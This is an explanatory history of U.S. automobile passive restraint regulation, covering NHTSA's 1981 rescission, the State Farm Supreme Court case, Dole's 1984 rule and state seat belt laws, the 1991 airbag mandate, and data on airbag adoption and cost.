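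NHTSA estimated that raising belt use from 11 to 60 percent would prevent 8,750 deaths and 176,900 serious injuries a year. If the benefits rise in proportion to belt use, the 13-point increase needed to cover the rule's cost would prevent about 2,300 deaths and 47,000 serious injuries a year. A 5-point increase would prevent about 900 deaths and 18,000 serious injuries, so the rule could have failed the agency's cost test and still saved hundreds of lives a year.

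The agency also feared that people might see detachable belts as an example of expensive, useless regulation, and that some would cut the belts out of their cars, leaving later owners with no protection. It hoped to persuade people to wear ordinary belts instead, and worried that resentment of the rule would make this harder.

Before withdrawing the rule, NHTSA considered applying it to small cars first, applying it to all cars at once, and leaving out the middle front seat. It rejected a requirement for continuous belts in a few paragraphs, reasoning that Congress had disliked the interlock and that many people had an irrational fear of being trapped in a crash. NHTSA did not consider requiring airbags. In its 280-page analysis, it described the airbag issue as "not in fact squarely before the Agency at this time."

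### Why insurers sued

State Farm and the National Association of Independent Insurers asked the D.C. Circuit to overturn the rescission. Insurers had campaigned for airbags for years and had a direct financial interest because they pay for many of the injuries that restraints could prevent. NHTSA estimated that if belt use reached 60 percent, people would save $4.3 billion a year on insurance premiums. Some insurers already offered 30 percent discounts on policies for cars with airbags.

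Doctors' groups, the Center for Auto Safety and New York's insurance regulator supported the insurers. The United Auto Workers did too, although the delay was supposed to help its members. The carmakers joined the case on NHTSA's side, along with the Pacific Legal Foundation, which had lost its challenge to Adams's rule three years earlier.

### The appeals court's ruling

In his opinion for the D.C. Circuit, Judge Mikva found the rescission arbitrary. NHTSA had found no proof that detachable belts would raise belt use by 13 percentage points, but Mikva thought the agency needed some evidence that use would not rise that much before it could withdraw a rule it had once considered lifesaving. He found "not one iota" of such evidence. The agency could have surveyed drivers or tested prototypes, and it had not explained why it did neither.

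Mikva also criticized NHTSA for treating the carmakers' plans as fixed. The standard called for protection that required no action by the occupant. If a detachable belt was no different from a manual one, it might not meet the standard, and the agency should have considered devices that did. NHTSA had also ignored Coleman's idea of a large demonstration program, which opponents of Adams's rule had long preferred. Mikva suspected that concern for a struggling industry had distorted the agency's analysis.

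Judge Edwards agreed that the agency lacked evidence about belt use, but he would not base the decision on its failure to consider alternatives. All three judges therefore accepted the argument about detachable belts, while only two relied on the argument about airbags. At the Supreme Court, the airbag argument had more support than the belt argument.

Mikva's opinion was weakest on Congress. He argued that its votes since 1974 showed a commitment to passive restraints, so the judges should examine the rescission more strictly than usual. But Congress had never passed a law requiring passive restraints, and in 1979 the House had voted 320 to 73 to let buyers choose ordinary belts.

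The insurers wanted the court to put the rule into effect by September 1982 or September 1983, but Mikva declined. Carmakers had begun dismantling their passive restraint programs within hours of the rescission and said they would need at least a year to restore them. NHTSA later told the court that, based on what the manufacturers said, carmakers could not practicably comply before September 1985. The court gave the agency 30 days to propose a schedule for reconsidering the rule, and in November 1982 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

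### Is withdrawing a rule the same as never making one?

The carmakers' trade association argued that judges should treat a rescission like a decision not to regulate in the first place. Courts rarely interfere with such decisions, because agencies have to choose how to spend limited time and money. On this view, NHTSA needed little justification for going back to having no passive restraint rule.

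All nine justices rejected the argument. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, first cited the 1966 Act, which provides for court review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a safety standard and makes no distinction among them. He also reasoned more generally that an agency that has issued a rule has already concluded from the evidence that the rule serves the purposes Congress set. When it withdraws the rule, it rejects its own earlier judgment and has to explain why.

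White acknowledged that agencies must be free to respond when circumstances change, but a change might call for a stricter rule as easily as for no rule. He accepted that withdrawing a rule may be easier to justify in practice, since it does not impose the costs of a new standard, but the agency must still meet the same test as when it issues one.

The Transportation Department's lawyers suggested a looser version of that test, in which a rule would need only the minimal rationality that courts require of a law passed by Congress. White replied that courts owe more deference to Congress than to an agency carrying out Congress's instructions.

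Justice White also rejected Mikva's stricter review. Congress's failure to veto the rule in 1977 might mean only that members trusted NHTSA's judgment, in which case they might also trust its later decision to rescind the rule. State Farm itself had dropped the argument for stricter review by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. The justices therefore applied ordinary arbitrary and capricious review, which made the ruling useful in disputes that had nothing to do with cars.

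### Nine votes on airbags

Every justice agreed that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by not considering an airbags-only rule. White said a court could overturn a decision on several grounds, and the one that applied here was failure to consider an important aspect of the problem.

Adams's rule had allowed airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA now believed that detachable automatic belts would not work, but in the same month that it withdrew the rule, it wrote that it had no basis for changing its earlier view that airbag technology was sound and effective. The Court reasoned that the problem with detachable belts could justify removing them from the list of acceptable devices, but could not by itself justify removing the whole requirement.

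White pointed out that NHTSA could hardly have overlooked airbags, since its 1969 proposal had been about inflatable restraints. The agency had added automatic belts later only because it thought they would protect people equally well. He wrote that the industry had fought the airbag for nearly a decade and lost, and that the agency should not abandon the standard just because carmakers had chosen an ineffective belt instead.

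In court, the carmakers and the government gave several reasons for not requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. These were serious concerns, but NHTSA had not cited them when it withdrew the rule, and judges may not uphold an agency's decision on grounds that lawyers supply afterward. Otherwise, an agency could act without having to show that it had considered the problem first.

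The government also objected that it could not have switched to an airbags-only rule without publishing a new proposal. White answered that NHTSA could have suspended the existing rule while it studied an airbags-only one.

The carmakers also argued that making NHTSA consider an airbags-only rule would amount to dictating its procedures. They relied on a 1978 Supreme Court ruling about nuclear power, which held that judges could not impose extra procedures on agencies or fault them for overlooking an obscure option. White replied that the Court was not requiring any particular procedure. He kept the airbag ruling narrow, reasoning that NHTSA had to consider airbags because the rule it was withdrawing already allowed them and the agency had found in 1977 that they were effective and worth their cost.

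### Five votes on detachable belts

The justices divided over whether NHTSA had also dismissed detachable belts too quickly. White and four others thought it had, though White considered this a closer question.

He first conceded more to the agency than Mikva had. NHTSA did not need direct proof that the belts would fail, and it could withdraw a rule because of serious uncertainty. But it had to explain how the available evidence led to its conclusion, and in general it should also explain why it was acting before looking for more evidence.

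The main evidence came from people who already owned cars with automatic belts:

| Car | Number sold | Interlock | Use of manual belts | Use of automatic belts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Rabbit, 1975–80 | About 350,000 | Yes | 34 percent | 84 percent |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1978–79 | 8,000 | Yes | 34 percent | 72 percent |
| Chevrolet Chevette, 1980 | 13,000 | No | 31 percent | 70 percent |

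Belt use more than doubled in every case. NHTSA did not expect the same result nationwide, because these cars had devices that discouraged people from unbuckling the belts and their buyers were not typical. Data from the 1980 Chevette weaken the first reason, since belt use barely fell when GM removed the interlock. The second is stronger, because about a third of these owners buckled up even with manual belts, roughly three times the national rate. White left it to the agency to decide how far the results applied to other drivers.

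He objected that NHTSA had overlooked inertia. Drivers have to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reconnected, protects them on every later trip until someone unbuckles it. That might not help people who refused to wear belts, but NHTSA's surveys suggested that 40 to 50 percent of people wore them at least some of the time. If 40 percent were at least occasional wearers and 11 percent were buckled up at any given moment, getting all the occasional wearers to leave their automatic belts connected would raise use by 29 points. The rule needed an increase of only 13 points to justify its cost, which it could have achieved by persuading fewer than half of them.

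Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices Lewis Powell and Sandra Day O'Connor, thought NHTSA had said enough on this point. He reasoned that belt use among people who chose automatic belts, and whose cars would not start unless the belts were connected, was little evidence of how people would use the belts if every buyer got them. The agency had accepted that use would probably rise somewhat but judged the gain too small to justify the cost. Rehnquist called its explanation "by no means a model" but adequate.

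He also linked the agency's change of position to the 1980 election, which he considered a legitimate reason to weigh the evidence differently. White agreed that an agency may change its view of the public interest even when circumstances have not changed, provided that it gives a reasoned analysis. They disagreed about whether NHTSA had given such an analysis for detachable belts.

Rehnquist's doubts about the surveys were reasonable, but White was judging whether NHTSA had dealt with the evidence it had. A small trial of detachable belts in 1981 might have settled whether they would increase belt use.

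The justices were also less divided over continuous belts, which could not be detached, than the vote suggests. White faulted NHTSA for treating these belts like interlocks, although a continuous belt does not stop anyone from driving and the agency had decided in 1978 that people could get out of one safely. Rehnquist did not join that part of the opinion, but he wrote separately that NHTSA should have explained why it did not keep continuous belts as an option. All nine justices therefore thought the agency should have explained why it dropped airbags and continuous belts, the two devices it had no evidence against.

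### What the Court left to the agency

The insurers won the case, but the ruling did not itself require passive restraints in cars. The Court disagreed with some of the appeals court's reasoning, so it set aside that court's judgment and sent the matter back to NHTSA for further consideration. The agency could require airbags, prohibit detachable belts, keep Adams's rule or amend it in some other way. As Rehnquist noted, it could also withdraw the rule again if it gave a rational explanation.

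The decision did not restore Adams's deadlines. Because NHTSA had never validly withdrawn the rule, it might have applied to cars built from September 1983, less than three months later. Few carmakers could have complied by then, since they had stopped preparing in 1981. White kept the rule from taking effect by finding that the agency had sufficient grounds to suspend it while reconsidering, but not to rescind it.

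The Department of Transportation suspended the requirement for another year to give itself time to respond. It issued a replacement in July 1984, and the first cars had to comply in September 1986, five years after the earliest deadline in Adams's rule.

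## How did the 1984 rule lead to a law requiring airbags?

In July 1984 Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's second Secretary of Transportation, issued a passive restraint rule that did not require airbags and that would lapse if enough states made people wear seat belts. Many states passed belt laws, but too few met her conditions, so the rule stayed in force. NHTSA then amended it so that for several years an airbag for the driver alone was enough. When Congress voted in 1991 to require two airbags in every new car, carmakers were already fitting driver's airbags in millions of cars.

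### Dole's rule

Dole's deputy, James Burnley, told Albaum that Dole personally wanted airbags on the road and thought a national fleet with only automatic belts would be the worst outcome for safety. Her staff also liked state belt laws, which would protect people in every car at once, while a rule for new cars would take many years to reach the whole fleet. Christopher DeMuth, who ran the White House office that reviewed regulations, argued for dropping the requirement, but Reagan approved Dole's plan. In the rule, the department conceded that, after the Supreme Court's decision, it could not justify another rescission "at this time."

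The rule covered the driver and the right front passenger. It applied to a growing share of each manufacturer's cars:

| Cars built from | Model year | Share that must have passive restraints |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | 1987 | 10 percent |
| September 1987 | 1988 | 25 percent |
| September 1988 | 1989 | 40 percent |
| September 1989 | 1990 | 100 percent |

Adams had started with large cars, but Dole let each company choose which models to equip first. She also encouraged companies to try airbags by counting a car as one and a half cars during the phase-in if it protected the driver with something other than an automatic belt and had a passive restraint for the passenger. A company that used only airbags could meet the 40 percent requirement by equipping about 27 percent of its cars.

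The whole requirement would be canceled if states with two thirds of the American population passed qualifying seat belt laws by April 1, 1989. Laws in the 16 most populous states would have been enough. To qualify, a law had to fine violators at least $25, excuse people only for medical reasons, and let courts reduce the damages an unbelted crash victim could recover. The state also had to run an education program and evaluate the law's effects.

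The department's estimates explain why Dole was willing to make this trade. Each estimate is the number of deaths a measure would prevent in a year, beyond those that belts were already preventing when 12.5 percent of people wore them. The figures for airbags and automatic belts assume that every car on the road has them.

| Measure | Deaths prevented a year (midpoint) |
|---|---|
| Automatic belts, if use rises to 20 percent | 750 |
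| Belt laws in every state, if use rises to 40 percent | 3,220 |
| Automatic belts, if use rises to 70 percent | 6,270 |
| Airbags, with lap belt use unchanged | 6,670 |
| Belt laws in every state, if use rises to 70 percent | 6,720 |

As in Coleman's 1976 estimates, belt laws would save about as many lives as airbags if they raised belt use to 70 percent, and they would work much sooner. If use rose only to 40 percent, they would save about half as many. The estimates for automatic belts varied most. NHTSA reported in its account of the public comments that John Graham of Harvard had surveyed seven experts, who expected detachable belts to raise use by about 10 percentage points, close to the least favorable case in the table.

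### Why she did not require airbags

Dole rejected an airbags-only rule for three reasons, according to Abeles (2004) in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*. She thought airbags were unlikely to be as cost-effective as automatic belts, even though they might protect people better. She feared that forcing an unfamiliar device on the public would cause a backlash. She also worried that a rule only airbags could satisfy would discourage work on alternatives, such as the "passive interior" General Motors was developing, which used padding and a redesigned steering column to protect people without restraints. Some critics also doubted that NHTSA had the legal power to issue such a rule, since the 1966 Act called for performance standards.

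Dole did not require continuous belts either, because she expected people to resent the inconvenience of a belt they could not detach. Carmakers could therefore use the same detachable belts that NHTSA had cited in 1981 as its reason for withdrawing Adams's rule. In a later case about the 1984 rule, the Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that the rule kept the 1977 requirement in essentially the same form. Carmakers later relied on the freedom of choice the rule gave them when people sued them over cars without airbags.

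Dole rejected the prediction that companies would install the cheapest device. She expected competition, fear of lawsuits and pride in their products to prevent that. She was mostly wrong during the phase-in, when manufacturers overwhelmingly chose automatic belts. The credit her rule gave for airbags did little to change this, since belts were still a cheaper way to comply.

### The campaign for belt laws

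Supporters of airbags called the cancellation clause the "trapdoor." In *Air Bag Decision*, Nader attributed the rule to Reagan and the chairman of General Motors rather than to Dole. He and Joan Claybrook predicted that carmakers would lobby for belt laws instead of building airbags.

The carmakers set up an organization, Traffic Safety Now, to campaign for seat belt laws state by state. Insurers and safety groups also wanted these laws, but in addition to passive restraints. Their strategy was to support each bill while trying to add at least one provision that would stop it from counting toward the two thirds.

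Most of the state belt laws were compromises. New York, the first state to act, set a maximum fine of $50 but no minimum. New Jersey capped its fine at $20. Illinois prohibited courts from reducing damages because a victim had not worn a belt. California's legislators included what lobbyists called a "poison pill," which would revoke the state's belt law immediately if the federal government counted it toward canceling the rule. By November 1985, 16 states had passed belt laws. The number reached 27 in 1986, then fell to 25 by the end of that year when Nebraska and Massachusetts repealed theirs.

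Dole's department declined to say whether any particular law qualified. Burnley said officials wanted to let the process run so that the country would benefit as much as possible from both belt laws and passive restraints. The carmakers kept lobbying because, without a decision from the department, they could not be sure that belt laws could no longer cancel the passive-restraint requirement. But Burnley also said that he and Dole were dismayed when safety groups deliberately weakened the laws, since the department had written its conditions to make the laws enforceable.

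State Farm sued again, arguing that the department could not hand its authority to the states and should have considered requiring both belt laws and passive restraints. The D.C. Circuit (1986) ruled that this challenge was premature because the department had not canceled anything. The court also rejected New York State's argument that Dole had failed to justify her decision not to require airbags or continuous belts.

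The judges also noted that states with half the country's population had passed laws that apparently fell short of the conditions. Even if every other state had passed a law that met them, those states would have held only half the population, short of the required two thirds. The carmakers could have avoided the rule only by persuading legislatures to rewrite existing laws or the Secretary to overlook their defects, and the court had said State Farm could return to court if the Secretary did that. The April 1989 deadline passed with little notice, and the rule applied to all cars from the 1990 model year.

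Albaum calls the 1984 rule the most influential decision in the history of airbag regulation, but he found no clear evidence that Dole had planned this result. The rule worked well partly because both sides had a reason to lobby for belt laws and neither could be certain of the outcome. If the carmakers had secured belt laws in a few large states early, the same clause could have ended the requirement.

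### What happened to belt use

In NHTSA's survey of 19 cities, the share of drivers wearing seat belts rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 42 percent in 1987 and 51 percent in 1991. Previous publicity campaigns had achieved nothing comparable. State belt laws were probably the main cause, since belt use in the first half of 1986 was 46 percent in states that had them and 39 percent across the whole survey. But nobody has measured the laws' effect separately from that of automatic belts, which were spreading at the same time.

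Belt use depended partly on how strictly the police enforced the law. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that use jumped when a law took effect and then slipped back. It stayed higher in states where an officer could stop a driver just for being unbelted. At the end of 1986, only 8 of the 25 states with belt laws allowed this, while the others required the police to have another reason for the stop. Dole's conditions did not forbid these weaker laws, so the insurers' strategy was not necessarily to blame. In Canada, where enforcement was stronger, 92 percent of drivers wore belts by October 1994.

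According to NHTSA's *Third Report to Congress*, 49 states eventually had seat belt laws, and national belt use reached 68 percent in December 1995. The 68 percent figure came from the states' own surveys and may be too high. NHTSA's first nationally representative survey, in late 1994, found 58 percent belt use.

Even so, the department was right that belt laws would work faster than new equipment. In mid-1995, almost 11 years after Dole's decision, only 27 percent of the cars and light trucks on the road had a driver's airbag, and 7 percent had one for the passenger.

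Automatic belts had mixed results. In 1987, 77 percent of drivers with nonmotorized automatic lap-and-shoulder belts were wearing them, well above the rate for drivers generally, though some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who bought new cars. Most owners of these belts had detached them, as NHTSA had predicted in 1981, but many evidently still buckled them by hand.

By 1992 NHTSA had enough data to estimate that the rise in manual belt use since 1983 had by itself reduced drivers' deaths by about 10 percent. Of the four types of automatic belt it studied, only motorized shoulder belts that could not be disconnected did clearly better, reducing deaths by 16 percent. The other three reduced deaths by 7 to 10 percent, so on average they protected drivers no better than manual belts did at the new rate of use.

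### One airbag is enough

The original rule required a passive restraint on both sides of the front seat, so a carmaker that fitted a driver's airbag still had to protect the passenger with an automatic belt or a second airbag. In October 1984 Ford asked NHTSA to accept a driver's airbag with an ordinary manual belt for the passenger. The agency agreed in August 1985, though such a car would count toward the phase-in as one car, not one and a half. This concession was due to end when the phase-in did, in September 1989.

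In June 1986 Ford asked for an extension. It said it did not have enough engineers to solve the remaining problems with passenger airbags while redesigning all its cars for the 1990 deadline. The problems included making igniters work in the cold and, most importantly, reducing the danger to children close to the bag. Ford argued that without more time, companies would turn to automatic belts, and airbags would disappear. If NHTSA agreed to the extension, Ford would probably put driver's airbags in most of its American-made family cars in the 1990 model year.

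Ford first took its case to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose board included executives of companies that had fought carmakers over airbags for more than a decade. The board backed Ford but wanted the extension to end with the 1993 model year. Joan Claybrook and Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety objected that Ford was exaggerating the difficulties and had the resources to build both airbags. Their suspicion was reasonable, given how carmakers had used earlier delays.

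But Ford was offering many airbags in return for the extension. Helen Petrauskas, one of its executives, told a Senate committee that it would produce closer to a million a year than half a million. Three quarters of the people killed in front seats were drivers, so a car with only a driver's airbag would provide much of the benefit of a car with two. In March 1987 NHTSA extended the concession, but only until September 1, 1993. From then on, every new car would need a passive restraint for the passenger, which gave manufacturers six years to develop a passenger airbag.

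### From a choice of devices to a mandate

Dole's rule did not cover light trucks, which include pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. Their sales had grown to about half those of cars, and deaths in them rose from 6,500 in 1984 to 8,300 in 1988. In March 1991 NHTSA extended the passive restraint requirement to light trucks, starting with 20 percent of those in the 1995 model year and reaching all of them in 1998. Manufacturers could still use detachable automatic belts. NHTSA had agreed in 1989 to consider a petition from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety to ban them, but apparently did nothing further.

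Before NHTSA had finished that rule, four senators introduced a bill to require airbags specifically. They considered automatic belts clearly inferior to airbags, especially detachable ones. Richard Bryan of Nevada was the main sponsor. The others included Brock Adams of Washington State, who had issued the 1977 rule as Secretary of Transportation. As introduced, the bill would have required two airbags in every car built from September 1995 and every light truck built from September 1997.

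The carmakers' trade association did not oppose the bill's aim, but it objected to a law that specified a technology instead of a level of performance, and it wanted more time. Congress moved the final deadline back by two years for cars and one year for light trucks. NHTSA's administrator, Jerry Curry, shared some of the association's concerns but did not oppose the bill. The insurance industry took no position. President George H. W. Bush signed the measure on December 18, 1991, as a small part of the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, a $155 billion transportation law.

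Eleven years earlier, the House had failed to pass a much weaker bill that would have required five companies to offer airbags on some of their cars. Abeles considers the spread of airbags almost inevitable by 1991 because buyers had come to accept them. About 27 percent of new cars in the 1990 model year already had a driver's airbag. The law removed the option of using automatic belts instead of airbags, but buyers disliked those belts, and by mid-1991 carmakers were reportedly planning to phase them out. Every car would need a passive restraint for the passenger from September 1993, so a company that gave up automatic belts had little choice but to fit a second airbag.

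Congress also included some protections for manufacturers, which remain in the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*. The airbag requirement sets no precedent for other safety standards, and Congress did not intend it to affect carmakers' liability for vehicles with or without airbags. If a supplier could not deliver parts because of an event outside the carmaker's control, NHTSA could temporarily exempt the affected vehicles, provided the carmaker later recalled them to install the missing airbags.

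### What became compulsory, and when

The Act ordered NHTSA to write the requirement into Standard 208 by September 1, 1993. The agency proposed the change in December 1992 and published the final rule in September 1993. It had few decisions left to make, because Congress had already fixed the percentages and dates:

| Vehicles built from | Model year | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, 1996 | 1997 | 95 percent with airbags for driver and front passenger | No airbag requirement |
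| September 1, 1997 | 1998 | All with both airbags | 80 percent with at least a driver's airbag |
| September 1, 1998 | 1999 | All with both airbags | All with both airbags |

In the 1998 model year, the remaining 20 percent of light trucks still had to meet the 1991 rule, which allowed automatic belts. The light truck requirement covered vehicles weighing up to 5,500 pounds empty and up to 8,500 pounds fully loaded, except walk-in delivery vans and vehicles made only for the Postal Service.

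Every front seat with a required airbag also had to have a manual lap-and-shoulder belt. Owners' manuals had to explain that the airbag supplemented the belt and did not replace it. Regulators had turned to airbags in 1969 because of the idea that a car could protect people who did nothing to protect themselves. Congress thus gave up that idea even as it required airbags. Manufacturers could still design the airbag as they liked, provided it passed the crash test in Standard 208.

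The Act probably changed light trucks more than cars. In 1995, before its first deadline, about 90 percent of new cars had both driver and passenger airbags, but only 18 percent of new light trucks had a passenger airbag.

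## Why did carmakers fit airbags before the law required them?

About 1 percent of new American cars had an airbag in the 1988 model year. The share reached 26 percent in 1990 and over 99 percent in 1995, two model years before the 1991 Act began to require airbags. Carmakers were partly responding to an earlier rule that every new car have some kind of passive restraint from September 1989. That deadline explains much of the timing, but automatic belts would also have met the rule and were cheaper. Carmakers probably chose airbags because buyers preferred them, while insurers and lawsuits mattered less.

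### Fitment rates

A device's fitment rate is the share of new cars sold in a model year that have it. The rates below come from Kahane. The airbag column covers cars with any frontal airbag, nearly all of which had one for the driver.

| Model year | What federal rules required | Cars with an airbag | Cars with a passenger airbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | No passive restraint | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1986 | No passive restraint | 0.5% | 0 |
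| 1987 | Passive restraints in 10% of cars | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 1988 | Passive restraints in 25% | 1.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 1989 | Passive restraints in 40% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 1990 | Passive restraints in all cars | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| 1991 | Same | 32.8% | 0.6% |
| 1992 | Same | 51.2% | 4.5% |
| 1993 | Same | 62.8% | 12.3% |
| 1994 | Passive restraint for the passenger too | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| 1995 | Same | 99.5% | 88.8% |
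| 1996 | Same | 99.98% | 93.2% |
| 1997 | Two airbags in 95% of cars | 100% | 100% |
| 1998 | Two airbags in all cars | 100% | 100% |

The two sharpest rises in airbag installation coincide with federal deadlines. The share of cars with an airbag grew eightfold in 1990, when the passive restraint requirement went from 40 percent of cars to all cars. The share with a passenger airbag rose from 12 to 55 percent in 1994, when a driver's airbag alone no longer met the requirement.

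Neither deadline required an airbag, however. Over 90 percent of 1987 and 1988 cars with passive restraints had automatic belts, as did over 70 percent of all new cars in 1990. The requirement then stayed the same until 1993 while the share of cars with an airbag rose from 26 to 63 percent, so something other than a new deadline must explain the increase.

Kahane's figure for 1989 may be too low. Albaum reports that companies sold more than 500,000 cars with driver's airbags that year, which would be 5 or 6 percent of the market. The increase in 1990 would still be more than fourfold.

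### Mercedes-Benz and the government's Tempos

Mercedes-Benz was the first company to sell airbags in the United States after General Motors stopped selling them in 1976. In January 1983 it announced that a driver's airbag would be an option on some 1984 models for $800 to $900. It sold the airbag together with belt pretensioners, which it had introduced in 1981 and which tighten a seat belt at the start of a crash. By the time Elizabeth Dole issued her passive restraint rule in July 1984, the option was selling out. Mercedes made the airbag standard on all its American cars in the 1986 model year, and by 1989 it was reportedly making money on the system, according to Abeles.

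Mercedes announced its decision 18 months before Dole's rule, so the rule cannot have caused it, although the Supreme Court was considering whether to revive the previous rule when Mercedes made the announcement. Mercedes showed that some people would pay for an airbag if the carmaker promoted it. But its customers were wealthy, and it sold only about 85,000 cars a year in the United States.

Raymond Peck, who had rescinded the passive restraint rule in 1981 as head of NHTSA, helped keep airbags available for cheaper cars. He accepted that airbags worked but believed the 1966 Act did not let him require them by name. Albaum credits him with using persuasion and federal contracts to save the few remaining suppliers. In the 1985 model year the government bought 5,000 Ford Tempos, an inexpensive family car, with driver's airbags. Early reports from government cars, police cars and Mercedes owners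 found that the airbags inflated when they should and that most occupants had minor injuries or none, but there were too few crashes to prove much statistically.

Ford then offered the same airbag to the public on the Tempo and its twin, the Mercury Topaz, for about $815. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had expected about 5 percent of buyers to choose it, or some 17,500 a year. By February 1987 Ford had sold 749. Dealers had to order the cars specially and seemed unenthusiastic, much as GM's dealers had been in the 1970s. Ford's chief executive, Donald Petersen, wrote to every dealer asking for support, and in May the company temporarily cut the price to $295.

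The sources disagree about how much this helped. Albaum counts 1,453 sales by May 1, while Abeles gives 10,000 to 12,000 for the first year. If both are right, most sales came after the price cut. In either case, few people had paid close to full price for an airbag in an ordinary car when Ford and Chrysler decided to build them in large numbers.

### The commitments of 1986 to 1988

Lee Iacocca had complained to President Nixon about the airbag rule in 1971, when he was president of Ford, and had repeated his opposition in a best-selling autobiography. In May 1988, as head of Chrysler, he announced that the company would make driver's airbags standard equipment. No American carmaker had publicly committed to this before. Chrysler bought full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" A month later Ford said that the 1989 Lincoln Continental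 would have airbags for the driver and the passenger, and airbags would be standard in 11 of its lines the year after.

The announcements were less sudden than they looked, because both companies had described their plans more than a year earlier, while NHTSA was deciding whether a driver's airbag alone should satisfy the passive restraint rule after 1989. Ford did so in its June 1986 request to the agency. Chrysler told a Senate committee in the winter of 1986–87 that airbags would be standard on at least one 1988 model and on most of its cars by 1990. GM later said it would build half a million cars with driver's airbags in the 1990 model year if NHTSA extended the concession.

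Chrysler made airbags standard without first selling them as an option. Albert Slechter, who handled the company's relations with the federal government, said there was little point in an option once every car had to have a passive restraint. Chrysler started with sporty cars and with large cars, in which airbags were easier to install. The first six models included the Dodge Diplomat, the Plymouth Gran Fury and the Chrysler LeBaron coupe and convertible, according to Automotive Fleet.

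The rule also reduced the extra cost of choosing an airbag. Ford's first choice for meeting the rule was a motorized belt, which added about $150 to the cost of a car. Engineers working for NHTSA estimated in 1988 that a driver's airbag for the Tempo would add $258 to the car's price if Ford made 350,000 a year. A company that had to install one or the other would therefore pay only about $110 more for the airbag, instead of the full $258 it would have paid without the rule. The two figures come from different sources and may not cover exactly the same costs.

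By the end of 1988, carmakers and suppliers had told the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that production of cars with driver's airbags would rise from 480,000 in the 1989 model year to 3.3 million in 1990. Production in 1990 fell about a million short of that forecast, but the companies had clearly planned the increase well in advance and timed it to the federal deadline.

### Did airbags get cheaper first?

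A fall in the cost of sensors and inflators could also have prompted carmakers to act. Abeles reports a series of studies in which engineers under contract to NHTSA took airbag systems apart and estimated what each would add to a car's retail price:

| Study | Car | Airbags | Made per year | Price at the time | In 2002 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Ford Tempo | Driver | 25,000 | $815 | $1,233 |
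| 1988 | Ford Tempo | Driver | 350,000 | $258 | $390 |
| 1988 | Mercedes 190E | Driver | 150,000 | $443 | $670 |
| 1992 | Toyota Camry | Driver | 300,000 | $308 | $387 |
| 1992 | Plymouth Acclaim | Driver | 300,000 | $226 | $284 |
| 1992 | Ford Crown Victoria | Both | 300,000 | $332 | $417 |
| 2000 | Ford Taurus | Both | 250,000 | $372 | $389 |

The estimated price of a Tempo airbag was more than two thirds lower at 350,000 a year than at 25,000. The price of a driver's airbag at high volume changed much less between 1988 and 1992. Adjusted for inflation, it was about the same for the Camry as for the Tempo, and about a quarter lower for the Acclaim. These are different cars with different systems, so the comparison is rough.

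Carmakers had known since the 1970s that making airbags in larger numbers lowered the price of each one, and NHTSA's 1984 estimates showed the same pattern. To get the low price, a company had to commit to making hundreds of thousands of airbags before it knew whether people would buy them. Abeles concludes that suppliers brought down the cost of inflators and other parts once regulation assured them of a market. Airbags therefore became cheaper mostly because companies had decided to build them in quantity, though the lower price then made it easier to fit them in cheaper cars.

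### What buyers wanted

A national survey for NHTSA in early 1986 found that more than 90 percent of people had heard of airbags, and 76 percent had accurate information about them. More people viewed airbags favorably than unfavorably. But only a third would pay as much for them as for a car stereo with a cassette player, which was roughly the government's estimate of their cost.

In the same survey, most people had not heard of automatic belts, and 60 percent said they would rather have an ordinary belt. Over the next few years, millions of people bought or rented cars in which a motor pulled a belt across their chest. Abeles suggests that some buyers chose an airbag mainly to avoid the automatic belt. If so, the passive restraint rule increased demand for airbags by making the alternative unpleasant.

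Interest in airbags was much stronger by 1990. That April the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety polled new-car dealers around Washington, D.C., and more than half said airbags were the safety feature their customers cared about most. In a national survey later that year, two thirds of respondents had recently seen or heard an advertisement about airbags. Half of that group wanted a car with an airbag, but only 2 percent had one. By March 1992, 67 percent of people planning to buy a new car called a driver's airbag very important. Insurers sponsored all three surveys, and people can call a device important without being willing to pay for it. Still, NHTSA described the public's preference for airbags over automatic belts as "almost immediate."

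A crash on March 12, 1990, gave carmakers unusually good publicity. Two Chrysler LeBarons, both with driver's airbags, collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, although only one was wearing a seat belt. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety documented the crash and acquired the cars, and Chrysler built a large television campaign around it. Helen Petrauskas of Ford believed that news stories about survivors created more demand than anything a particular company did. The LeBaron crash may have helped sales in 1991 and afterward, but it came about halfway through the 1990 model year, too late to have caused that year's jump.

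Crash-test ratings, another possible source of demand, do not explain why airbags spread when they did. Since 1979, NHTSA had published results from tests in which it drove cars carrying belted dummies into a barrier at 35 miles an hour. Kahane estimates that 97 percent of new cars in the 1986 model year had improvements related to these tests, but almost none of those cars had airbags. Carmakers could evidently improve their results in other ways.

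It is also unclear when buyers began to care more about safety. In the polls Abeles combines, fewer than 10 percent of people called safety the most important feature of a car in the 1980s, and roughly a third did from 1996 onward. Different firms conducted the earlier and later polls, and there are no figures between 1987 and 1996. The change could have come before airbags became common or after years of advertising for them.

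In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, the economists Mannering and Winston (1995) made the strongest argument that buyer demand led carmakers to offer airbags. They studied how much people would pay for airbags and how carmakers responded, and found that companies offered them because buyers were willing to pay. That willingness grew as buyers heard about real crashes from friends and the media. They concluded that the market had generally worked efficiently and that the case for safety regulation was in doubt.

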